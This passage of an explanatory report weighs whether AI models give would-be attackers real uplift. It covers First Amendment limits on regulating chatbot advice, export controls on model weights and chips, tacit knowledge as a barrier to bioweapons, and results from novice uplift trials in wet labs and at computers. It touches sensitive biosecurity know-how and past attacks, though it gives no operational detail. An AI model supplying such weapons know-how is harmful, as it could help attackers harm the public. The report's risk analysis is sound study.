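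The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) made such classifications harder to defend. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor whose therapy consists only of talking, said this violated her right to free speech. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the law, as applied to her, discriminated by viewpoint. The Court held that calling her words a treatment did not make them conduct, and it told the lower courts to review the law much more strictly.

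Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing in passages quoted by Ms. Magazine (2026) that talk therapy is medical treatment and asking why states should not regulate it like other medical care. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* warns that the decision greatly reduces the authority to enforce professional standards on advice. That reading may prove too broad, because Justice Elena Kagan wrote separately that a law restricting a subject without favouring one side would raise a harder question.

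The majority also distinguished rules about who may practise from rules about what a professional may say, and noted that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications. Three weeks later the Court declined to hear Jones's case, which left his defeat in place without endorsing the reasoning behind it. His lawyers at the Institute for Justice called this a blow to free speech (Suderman (2026)), and in May they asked the Court to reconsider. 360 Virtual Drone Services' *Petition for Rehearing* (2026) argues that *Chiles* undermines the basis of the earlier ruling.

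Neither case protects someone who coaches an attacker. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court said governments can restrict speech closely connected to a separate crime, such as offers to sell contraband. It also discussed *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case about a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist organisations. In that case, the Court applied strict review because the ban covered speech, but upheld the ban even for advice on resolving disputes peacefully.

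General instruction is much better protected. A state can require a licence to practise law but not to run a website that comments on legal issues, according to a legal treatise quoted in the drone case. Chatbots fall between the two, because they are open to everyone, like a website, but tailor their advice to one person's situation, as a professional does. If a state required users to hold a chemistry credential before a chatbot could answer certain questions, courts would have to decide whether the chatbot was more like the website or the professional. An AI company that voluntarily required the credential would not face this problem, because the First Amendment limits the government, not private firms.

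### Controls on model weights and chips

In January 2025, a BIS rule extended export controls to AI models themselves by requiring licences to send the weights of some of the most advanced models abroad. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that met security conditions.

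The control covered only closed weights, which developers do not release, and companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May (Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*). That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. BIS formally removed the control on weights in November 2026, so nobody can judge from experience how well it would have worked. It might have made it harder for a foreign government to obtain a powerful model through a friendly company. It would not have stopped anyone from asking that model questions through a website or downloading an open-weight model.

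Controls on chips have lasted longer, although the government has both loosened and tightened them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Applicants had to list remote users from China and several other countries, and recipients had to check their customers to prevent unauthorised access. In May, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even at their sites in other countries.

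That still left Chinese companies free to rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. A rule of 19 November limits this, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among them.

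Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, because BIS fears that buyers there could pass the chips on. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on physical shipments.

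These controls are better suited to slowing a state or a large company than to stopping an individual. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive chips, which come from a few manufacturers and sit in buildings that inspectors can visit. A person who wants advice needs only a tiny share of one chip's time, far below any threshold in the November rule. Chip controls could still affect individuals indirectly by delaying the powerful open-weight models that Chinese companies release, but they do nothing about models that people have already downloaded. They also don't apply to attackers in the United States. Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, was in the country when he asked ChatGPT about explosives, so he could have received the same answers under the strictest version of these rules.

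## Scarce expertise as a barrier that no law created

American law lets anyone read a great deal of dangerous knowledge, yet very few people have used it to build a biological or nuclear weapon, partly because reading is not enough to build one. How much safety people lose when AI makes expertise easy to get depends on how much its scarcity was preventing misuse.

### Why long training might limit misuse

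Long training could limit misuse even if nobody checks people's records. It takes years, puts students among colleagues who may notice something wrong, gives graduates a career to lose, and keeps the number of capable people small.

The evidence on whether training time deters attackers is mostly indirect. Righetti used case studies of terrorist plots and a survey of biosecurity experts and forecasters to estimate how long a would-be attacker would keep working on a biological weapon. By this estimate, about half give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to work for one month, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. The figures are rough, because much of the evidence comes from bombings and shootings, but they suggest that hardly anyone would complete a doctorate in order to carry out an attack. Long training does not deter people who form the intention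 after qualifying. Harold Shipman, for example, was already a doctor before his first known murder.

The number of people who could carry out a dangerous biology project depends partly on whether their colleagues would notice. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two estimates of how many Americans have the skills and facilities to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organisation, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many if industry is included. Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, estimated 40 to 70. Montague assumed that only one person in a hundred could use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough, and the two men disagreed about whether anyone would notice a colleague working there at night. Both estimates are small compared with the hundreds of thousands of people who work in biology, but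 they differ by a factor of about a hundred, so the size of the capable group is very uncertain.

The rarity of biological attacks doesn't prove that scarce skill prevented them. The laboratory professionals Olvera interviewed also think biological weapons are a bad choice for most purposes. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and a bomb or a gun is cheaper and more predictable.

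### Engineers among violent extremists

A good career should make people less willing to risk prison or death. *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2009) offers a partial test. Gambetta and Hertog listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world and traced the education of 284, of whom 69% had been to university. The enrolment rate in the Arab world in the 1980s was about 12%. They found the subject of study for 178 people, and 78 of those (44%) had chosen engineering, compared with 18% of male students in the countries the militants came from.

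Gambetta and Hertog looked for signs that these groups recruited people for technical skill and found none. Personal trust seemed to matter more, and a few specialists usually made the bombs. In an interview with Good Authority about their later book, Gambetta and Hertog said that engineers were no more likely than other graduates to do technical work, and that 15% of those with a known role made bombs. They also noted in their article that good explosives are much harder to obtain than to use, which is an argument for controlling materials.

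Their own explanation is partly temperament and partly disappointment. Engineering seems to attract an unusual number of people who want order and clear answers, and radical Islamist groups promise both. In many Middle Eastern countries, engineering students were also among the most ambitious of their generation, but then could not find the jobs they expected. Saudi Arabia, where engineers had good job prospects throughout, is the exception. Only two of the 20 Saudi militants whose subject was known had studied engineering.

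The Saudi figures support the idea that a career restrains people, though there are only 20 cases. They also suggest that training without a career at the end of it may make people more likely to become militants. The study does not show that engineers in general are dangerous, since very few became militants and left-wing groups outside the Muslim world had almost no engineers. But years of demanding technical education did not filter out people who were prepared to kill.

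### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Olvera counts this as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Research Council review found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

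If the Justice Department was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, his training did almost nothing to restrain him, contrary to what might be expected. Ivins had worked with anthrax for about two decades and had a respected career in vaccine research. His colleagues saw him regularly, and he helped the FBI examine one of the letters. In emails to a friend in 2000 and 2001, he described paranoid and delusional thoughts. A panel of behavioural experts who reviewed his medical records concluded in 2011 that his history should have kept him from getting a security clearance.

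Scarcity did help investigators afterwards. Few laboratories held the strain of anthrax in the letters, so the FBI had a limited number of people to examine, although it spent years on the wrong scientist first. But scarce expertise protects against outsiders much better than against insiders, who already have the skill.

### Know-how that is hard to write down

Much of what experts know is tacit, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied how British laboratories copied a new type of laser. None built a working one from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already made the laser work, and some of those people could not say which details mattered.

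*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory, such as a steady hand. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members depend on one another's expertise. An AI model can most easily supply the weak kind, because it can be put into words. The model can describe a hand movement but can't practise it for the user, and it can't replace a team that has worked together for years, at least if it only provides advice.

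The strongest historical evidence comes from state weapons programmes. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued from the history of these weapons and their designers' recollections that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If all the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to rediscover part of the work. According to a popular account of their research in *The Independent*, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because he expected the bomb to be easy to design. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The need for tacit knowledge may be another reason why *The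 Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb apparently helped nobody build one.

Biological work can be even harder to reproduce, because living things respond to small changes in their surroundings. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes how a Soviet institute in Russia sent its design for an anthrax weapon to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory had professional staff, government support, detailed instructions and samples, but could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work there. Adapting the process to local conditions then took another three years, and production succeeded only after five years in all. In civilian science, *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (2011) cites interviews with the team that first made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which suggest that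 even virologists familiar with the methods found the work slow and difficult to repeat.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to do this kind of work in secret. Righetti estimates that it spent the equivalent of about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Its scientists included Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology, and Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry. Its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless.

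The cult then relied on sarin, a nerve agent, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. Aum's record therefore supports the idea that the need for biological know-how is a serious barrier, even to a rich group with graduates in its ranks. But the barrier did not stop the killing, because the cult substituted a weapon its chemists could make, with far worse results than its biological attacks had produced.

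Secrecy probably made Aum's scientific work harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* examines the cult alongside the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes. According to a summary by Eukaryote Writes Blog, secrecy forces programme leaders to trust results that they cannot easily check. It also makes it harder to ask outsiders for help. AI could reduce these difficulties somewhat, since an attacker could ask a model questions without revealing the project to another person.

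### How quickly people learn laboratory skills

Jia and colleagues, who wrote their article for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in October 2026, think people have made too much of tacit knowledge. They object to treating it as a single barrier. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they arrange skills by how long a beginner needs to acquire them:

| Skill | Time to learn |
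|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Many people have the skills near the top of the table, and only those near the bottom require the judgement that makes experts scarce. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some 7,500 students enter an international competition in engineering biological systems each year. Amateurs also learn in community laboratories or at home. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only these basic skills, so a determined person could gain in months the laboratory experience that some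 security experts rely on attackers lacking.

The degree figures are good evidence of how many people can learn, but weaker evidence of how well they would manage alone. Students have teachers, working equipment and classmates who have just made the same mistake. A person hiding a project has none of these unless they join a class, where other people might notice them. Even by Righetti's estimate, most would-be attackers who could keep at the work for one month would not last three, so a few months of practice might still deter many of them.

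Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives a fuller case for doubting that AI can replace scarce expertise. She argues that tacit knowledge includes habits that experts don't know they have and knowledge shared across a team or an organisation. Some writers conclude that AI can supply tacit knowledge, but they define it narrowly, as tips that an expert could put into words. Written procedures have to be adjusted in every new laboratory, because equipment, supplies and even the water differ. Beginners who get bad advice from a model can't tell that it is bad. She also objects to assessments that stop once someone has produced a dangerous organism, because the organism is not yet a weapon. Each later stage needs different skills, and a failure at one can ruin the work done before it.

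The two sides disagree mainly about what an attacker has to achieve. The Soviet factory had to mass-produce a weapon that met military standards, while a lone attacker might settle for something crude and unreliable. If a crude attempt can still cause a disaster, the basic skills matter most and SecureBio's warning is justified. But if nearly every route also requires diagnosing unfamiliar failures, scarce expertise remains a strong barrier. Jia and colleagues assert that the simplest route needs only basic skills, but they sensibly withhold the details that would prove it. The historical failures are important evidence because they happened to people with far more support than a lone attacker would have, but nearly all happened before anyone could ask an AI model for help.

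Laboratory trials with novices have begun to test this. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of one trial, suggests that wrong advice from the models, as well as a lack of tacit knowledge, held the novices back. If so, better models could remove part of the difficulty even if novices' practical skills do not improve.

Automation could remove more of this barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment, so the customer needs less practical skill. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved no living cells or animals. The laboratory's staff now supply the tacit knowledge that the customer would otherwise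 need, and they may be in a position to refuse a suspicious request.

### The risk chain

Even if AI helps many more people, it is not obvious that beginners would become a greater danger than experts. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a simple model of this question in *Who Should We Fear More*. They treat an attack as a chain of steps from intent to the release of a biological agent, and an attacker has to pass every one. Each attacker has a level of "power", meaning their skill and resources. The number of attackers falls steeply as power rises, following a power law, so weak attackers are very common and powerful ones are rare.

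The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for weak attackers, climbs quickly in the middle and levels off near certainty for powerful ones. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all N of them is the product of the separate chances:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

When an attack takes several steps, the chances of passing each one multiply, which lowers a weak attacker's chance of success far more than a powerful one's. Suppose that a weak attacker has a 10% chance of passing each step and a powerful one has a 90% chance, and that there are a thousand times as many weak attackers. With six steps, an attack is about 530 times as likely to come from a powerful attacker as from a weak one. With two steps, it is about 12 times as likely to come from a weak one. These numbers are only illustrative, but Sandberg and Nelson also find that powerful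 attackers are the likely source of an attack when the chain of steps is long, and that weak ones can quickly become the more likely source as it gets shorter.

A model that gives good advice on several steps at once would have much the same effect as reducing the number of steps. But Sandberg and Nelson found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one largely determines who succeeds. Help with the easy steps then changes little. A control that keeps one step difficult, such as a permit for an essential material, can do more to prevent misuse than several mild obstacles.

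Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that ensuring a new organism can spread is vastly harder than any other step. Its ability to spread depends mostly on the people, animals and places it encounters, so its designers can't calculate this and would need extensive testing in realistic conditions. In Montague's view, only a large and well-funded programme could do that, and AI would not help much because the missing information has to come from the outside world. He therefore prefers using intelligence agencies to find such programmes over restricting access for large numbers of researchers.

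Montague's argument covers only new organisms capable of causing a global catastrophe. It gives little reason to worry less about smaller attacks with known agents, such as the anthrax letters, which did not depend on spread from person to person. He also credits Sandberg and Nelson with finding that many weak attackers make up most of the danger, but they claim this in their abstract only for chains with few steps.

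People who work on biological risk disagree about which actors to focus on. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Cassidy Nelson, a co-author of the risk-chain model, and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, who think AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and terrorist groups. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the risk to the many poorly resourced people who might act if the technology became widely available. Both views are compatible with the risk-chain model, because which actors matter most depends on how many hard steps remain.

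### Why a larger group could matter more than better attackers

Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake when expertise stops being scarce. Suppose that 10,000 people have the skill for some kind of attack, that one in a million of them has the intent in any year, and that 10% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is:

10,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year

Suppose ten thousand people have the expertise to attempt an attack, one in a million of them tries in a given year, and 10% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. If AI makes an attempt feasible for ten million people, who are just as likely to try but succeed only 1% of the time, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year, or one in ten years. The risk is a hundred times higher even though the typical attacker is much less competent, because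 the number of people has risen a thousandfold and their success rate has fallen only tenfold.

The result is sensitive to what the newcomers are like and to what else stands in their way:

| Assumption | Capable people | Intent per year | Success | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise is scarce | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 0.001 |
| Expertise is cheap | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.1 |
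| Newcomers have the intent a tenth as often | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 0.01 |
| A separate control stops 99% of attempts | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.001 |

All of these figures are invented, and the intent rate is the hardest to defend. The example assumes that the rate is the same among newcomers as among experts. It could be higher among experts, because people who already want to do harm may seek out the training, or higher among newcomers, if an easier task tempts people who would otherwise never have considered it. The final row shows why controls on materials matter more as expertise spreads. A control that stops 99 of every 100 attempts would cancel the increase, provided that AI did not also help people get around it.

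The second row also implies ten attempts a year, nearly all of them failures. Failed attempts can leave behind records of purchases, injuries and witnesses, so the police would have many more chances to intervene than they do when an expert works quietly for years, but they would also have many more people to watch.

Righetti's inputs show how the balance might shift in a more realistic case. The first group is about 150,000 people worldwide who have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money for the equipment. Each is assumed to have a 20% chance of being able to make a virus in a laboratory, and 0.3 in a million are assumed to try in a given year. The figures are 1% and 0.03 in a million for 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 0.1% and 0.01 in a million for 200 million others.

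Multiplying these inputs, before allowing for arrests or other defences, attributes about half of the expected laboratory successes to the biologists with doctorates. Righetti then supposes that AI coaching raises the three groups' chances of success to 40%, 11% and 1%, and that people without doctorates become twice as likely to try. The biologists' share falls to about a tenth, even though their success rate has doubled. Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts this change when the steps in a chain get easier.

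Righetti considers the evidence good on the number of people but poor on intent and laboratory success. Researchers can measure laboratory success by giving novices an AI model and a harmless version of the task, but they have no comparable way to measure intent.

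## What trials show about AI help for novices and experts

An uplift trial tests whether AI helps people do a task better than they could without it. Researchers recruit volunteers with similar backgrounds, randomly assign them to two groups and give everyone the same task. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

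Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more capable or motivated, which would make the AI look more useful than it is. The control group gets the internet because a would-be attacker already has it, and comparing AI with no help at all would credit AI with what a search engine can find. In biology, researchers also need a harmless task that takes much the same skills as a dangerous one. Careful researchers register their main measure before they see any results, so they can't later pick whichever measure gives the most striking result. They also don't tell the people who judge the work which group produced it.

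### Why a benchmark score is not uplift

AI developers rely more often on benchmarks than on trials. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that a model answers without a human user. They are easy to repeat for each new model, and the scores can be surprisingly high. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

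In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading AI safety evaluations as experiments and asking what each one measured and what claims that supports. A benchmark measures a model's answers to questions written by experts, who include the relevant details and use the right terms. Novices often can't do that. They also may not notice a wrong answer, and in a laboratory they have to carry out the steps of a correct one by hand.

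Low benchmark scores used to be reassuring, because a model that did worse than experts could hardly replace them. Models now beat experts on most of the biology tests, so METR argues that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk. A high score means danger is possible, so researchers have to find out what people can do with the model.

In medicine, the gap between how AI models perform alone and how people perform when using them can be large. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some participants used one of three AI models, and a control group used any source they liked. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in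 about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the control group.

The models could supply enough medical knowledge, but people often didn't benefit from it because they left out important symptoms or did not pick the right suggestion from several. AI models score very highly on medical licensing exams, so this trial also suggests that these exams are a poor test of whether a model will help a patient. A doctor who passes the exam has also learned to ask a confused person the right questions. The models in the trial dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at this.

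### Active Site's laboratory trial

The largest published trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 novices and gave them eight weeks to teach themselves laboratory biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

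Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Active Site blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group assignment.

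The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Active Site told participants what to produce but not how, and nobody showed them how the equipment worked. They chose materials from a list that included unnecessary items, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

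Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, and the trial's main measure was how many people completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
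| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. The difference was far from statistically significant.

AI looked more helpful on the single tasks, where the group with AI did better on four of the five. The clearest gap was in growing human cells. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, with success rates of 80% with AI and 63% without. This result calls for some caution because Hong and colleagues made so many comparisons that one was fairly likely to look significant by chance.

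More than half of the control group also grew the cells. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard because it takes clean technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. The result supports Jia and colleagues' argument that some supposedly tacit skills are easier to pick up than security experts assume. In both groups, more than four-fifths of participants failed at the other two core tasks.

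AI helped people get started and get further, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The group with AI was ahead at every step except the final step of assembling DNA. In a statistical model, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into a finished product, but might also stay stuck at a late step.

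Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both they and the participants without AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool or what a healthy sample looks like. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

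### What nine successes can and cannot rule out

The main result depends on the nine participants who finished. If two more of the 77 participants with AI had finished, their success rate would have been 7.8%, slightly higher than that of the group without AI. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting people's chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

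The trial can rule out a very large effect much better than a moderate one. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with AI would complete the core tasks. At that rate, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but four did. Active Site had planned for an even larger effect, from about 19% without AI to 40% with it.

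So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed a smaller effect that still mattered. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling would matter to someone worried about misuse because roughly twice as many novices could do this work. The lack of a significant difference is therefore good evidence against the more alarming forecasts but weak evidence that AI gave no help.

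Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success at a hypothetical task typical of those in the trial by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85% probability that AI helped at all. For the core sequence, the estimate was lower, at 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

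Even a factor of 1.42 can matter, because gains at separate steps can multiply, just as the difficulties do in Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain. If AI raised the chance of passing each of six independent steps by that factor, it would raise the chance of passing all six about eightfold. The core tasks showed no sign of this, presumably because AI did not help people finish assembling DNA. The AI models of mid-2025 seem to have made at least one hard step barely any easier.

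The trial provides no evidence that models from mid-2025 could raise success rates elevenfold, as Righetti assumed AI coaching would for science graduates. It doesn't refute his figures either, because they concern a complete project and stronger coaching.

An average can also hide big differences between people. Some participants barely used the AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a photograph. Participants who used the AI more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone does not seem to help. A determined attacker who spent months learning how to question a model might still get more from it than these volunteers did.

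Active Site also gave its participants most of what licences and permits can control: a stocked laboratory, all the necessary materials and a legitimate reason to be there. They did not have to place a suspicious order, hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one project. But unlike an attacker, they could not study outside the sessions or ask another person for help. With the other barriers removed, the trial measured how much a lack of skill still held novices back. Nine novices, about one in 17, overcame this within eight weeks, five of them without AI.

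Most of the forecasters changed their views only a little after seeing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also estimated the risk if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate for that case was 0.7%, about double their initial 0.3%.

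### How much of the failure was bad advice

Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, examined participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks to find out to what extent wrong advice explained the failures in Active Site's trial. They concentrated on assembling DNA, the one task at which the group with AI did slightly worse. Before starting the lab work, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to join and which method to use. They could do this entirely on a computer, so an AI model should have been good at it.

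The original analysis suggested that the manual work was the main obstacle. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and 56 of those appeared to have asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt, they found that 27 had combined the wrong pieces and four others had used the wrong method.

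That left 29 people whose approach could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the manual part may therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with 16% for the whole group. People started from a wrong plan partly because the models often gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues also noticed that the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the control group but were no more likely to ask for the right things.

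If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted the right approach may also have been more careful at the bench. Most of the extra 13 would still have failed to complete the core sequence, since fewer than one in five people with AI produced the virus. Bad advice therefore explains part of the failure but leaves a large part unexplained.

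According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle poorly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who often do not know how to ask. Both findings are a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but they concern the models' advice and not what people do with it, so only another trial with people can measure the uplift.

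*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment, in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. Three people with AI completed the three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one person without it.

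Ten people are far too few to show that AI caused this difference, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck. The paper also gives inconsistent totals for the control group's second attempts. The paper's observations are more useful than its numbers. In preparatory sessions using a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, the model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers had expected beginners to prefer spoken and visual guidance, but most found it distracting and went back to text. The o1 model did not make the red-button mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

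All of these laboratory results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, which is old for AI. METR counted four major new models released while Active Site's trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and METR thinks experienced staff are harder to find than money. METR recommends running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using them to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still a good guide.

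Before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis, Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters what a repeat of the trial would find. The median forecast was that 7% of people with 2026 models would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% with 2030 models. These forecasts now look cautious, because the forecasters had just learned that they had overestimated AI and did not know how much of the failure came from correctable mistakes. But better advice may not improve a novice's manual work.

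### What novices achieve at a computer

AI helps novices much more when they can do the whole task on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written questions both with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could write software, and most of them did one long programming task. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

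Even the bottom of that interval is above the top of the range for the pooled estimate from Active Site's trial. The two studies used models from about the same period, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. A good answer is enough to complete a task on a computer, but a laboratory task still takes several days of work after that, during which other things can go wrong.

The multiplier also makes the novices sound more capable than they were. A commentary on the study, *Novice Uplift?* (2026), puts the success rates at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Novices with AI still answered most of these very hard questions incorrectly. They beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

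The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, as in the medical trial. People overruled good advice, asked poor questions or didn't get the model's best answers. This gap offers some protection against misuse, but probably only temporarily, because people can learn to trust good answers and developers can make the models easier to use. The protection also depends on users taking part in the work, because someone who simply copies the model's answer gets the model's score.

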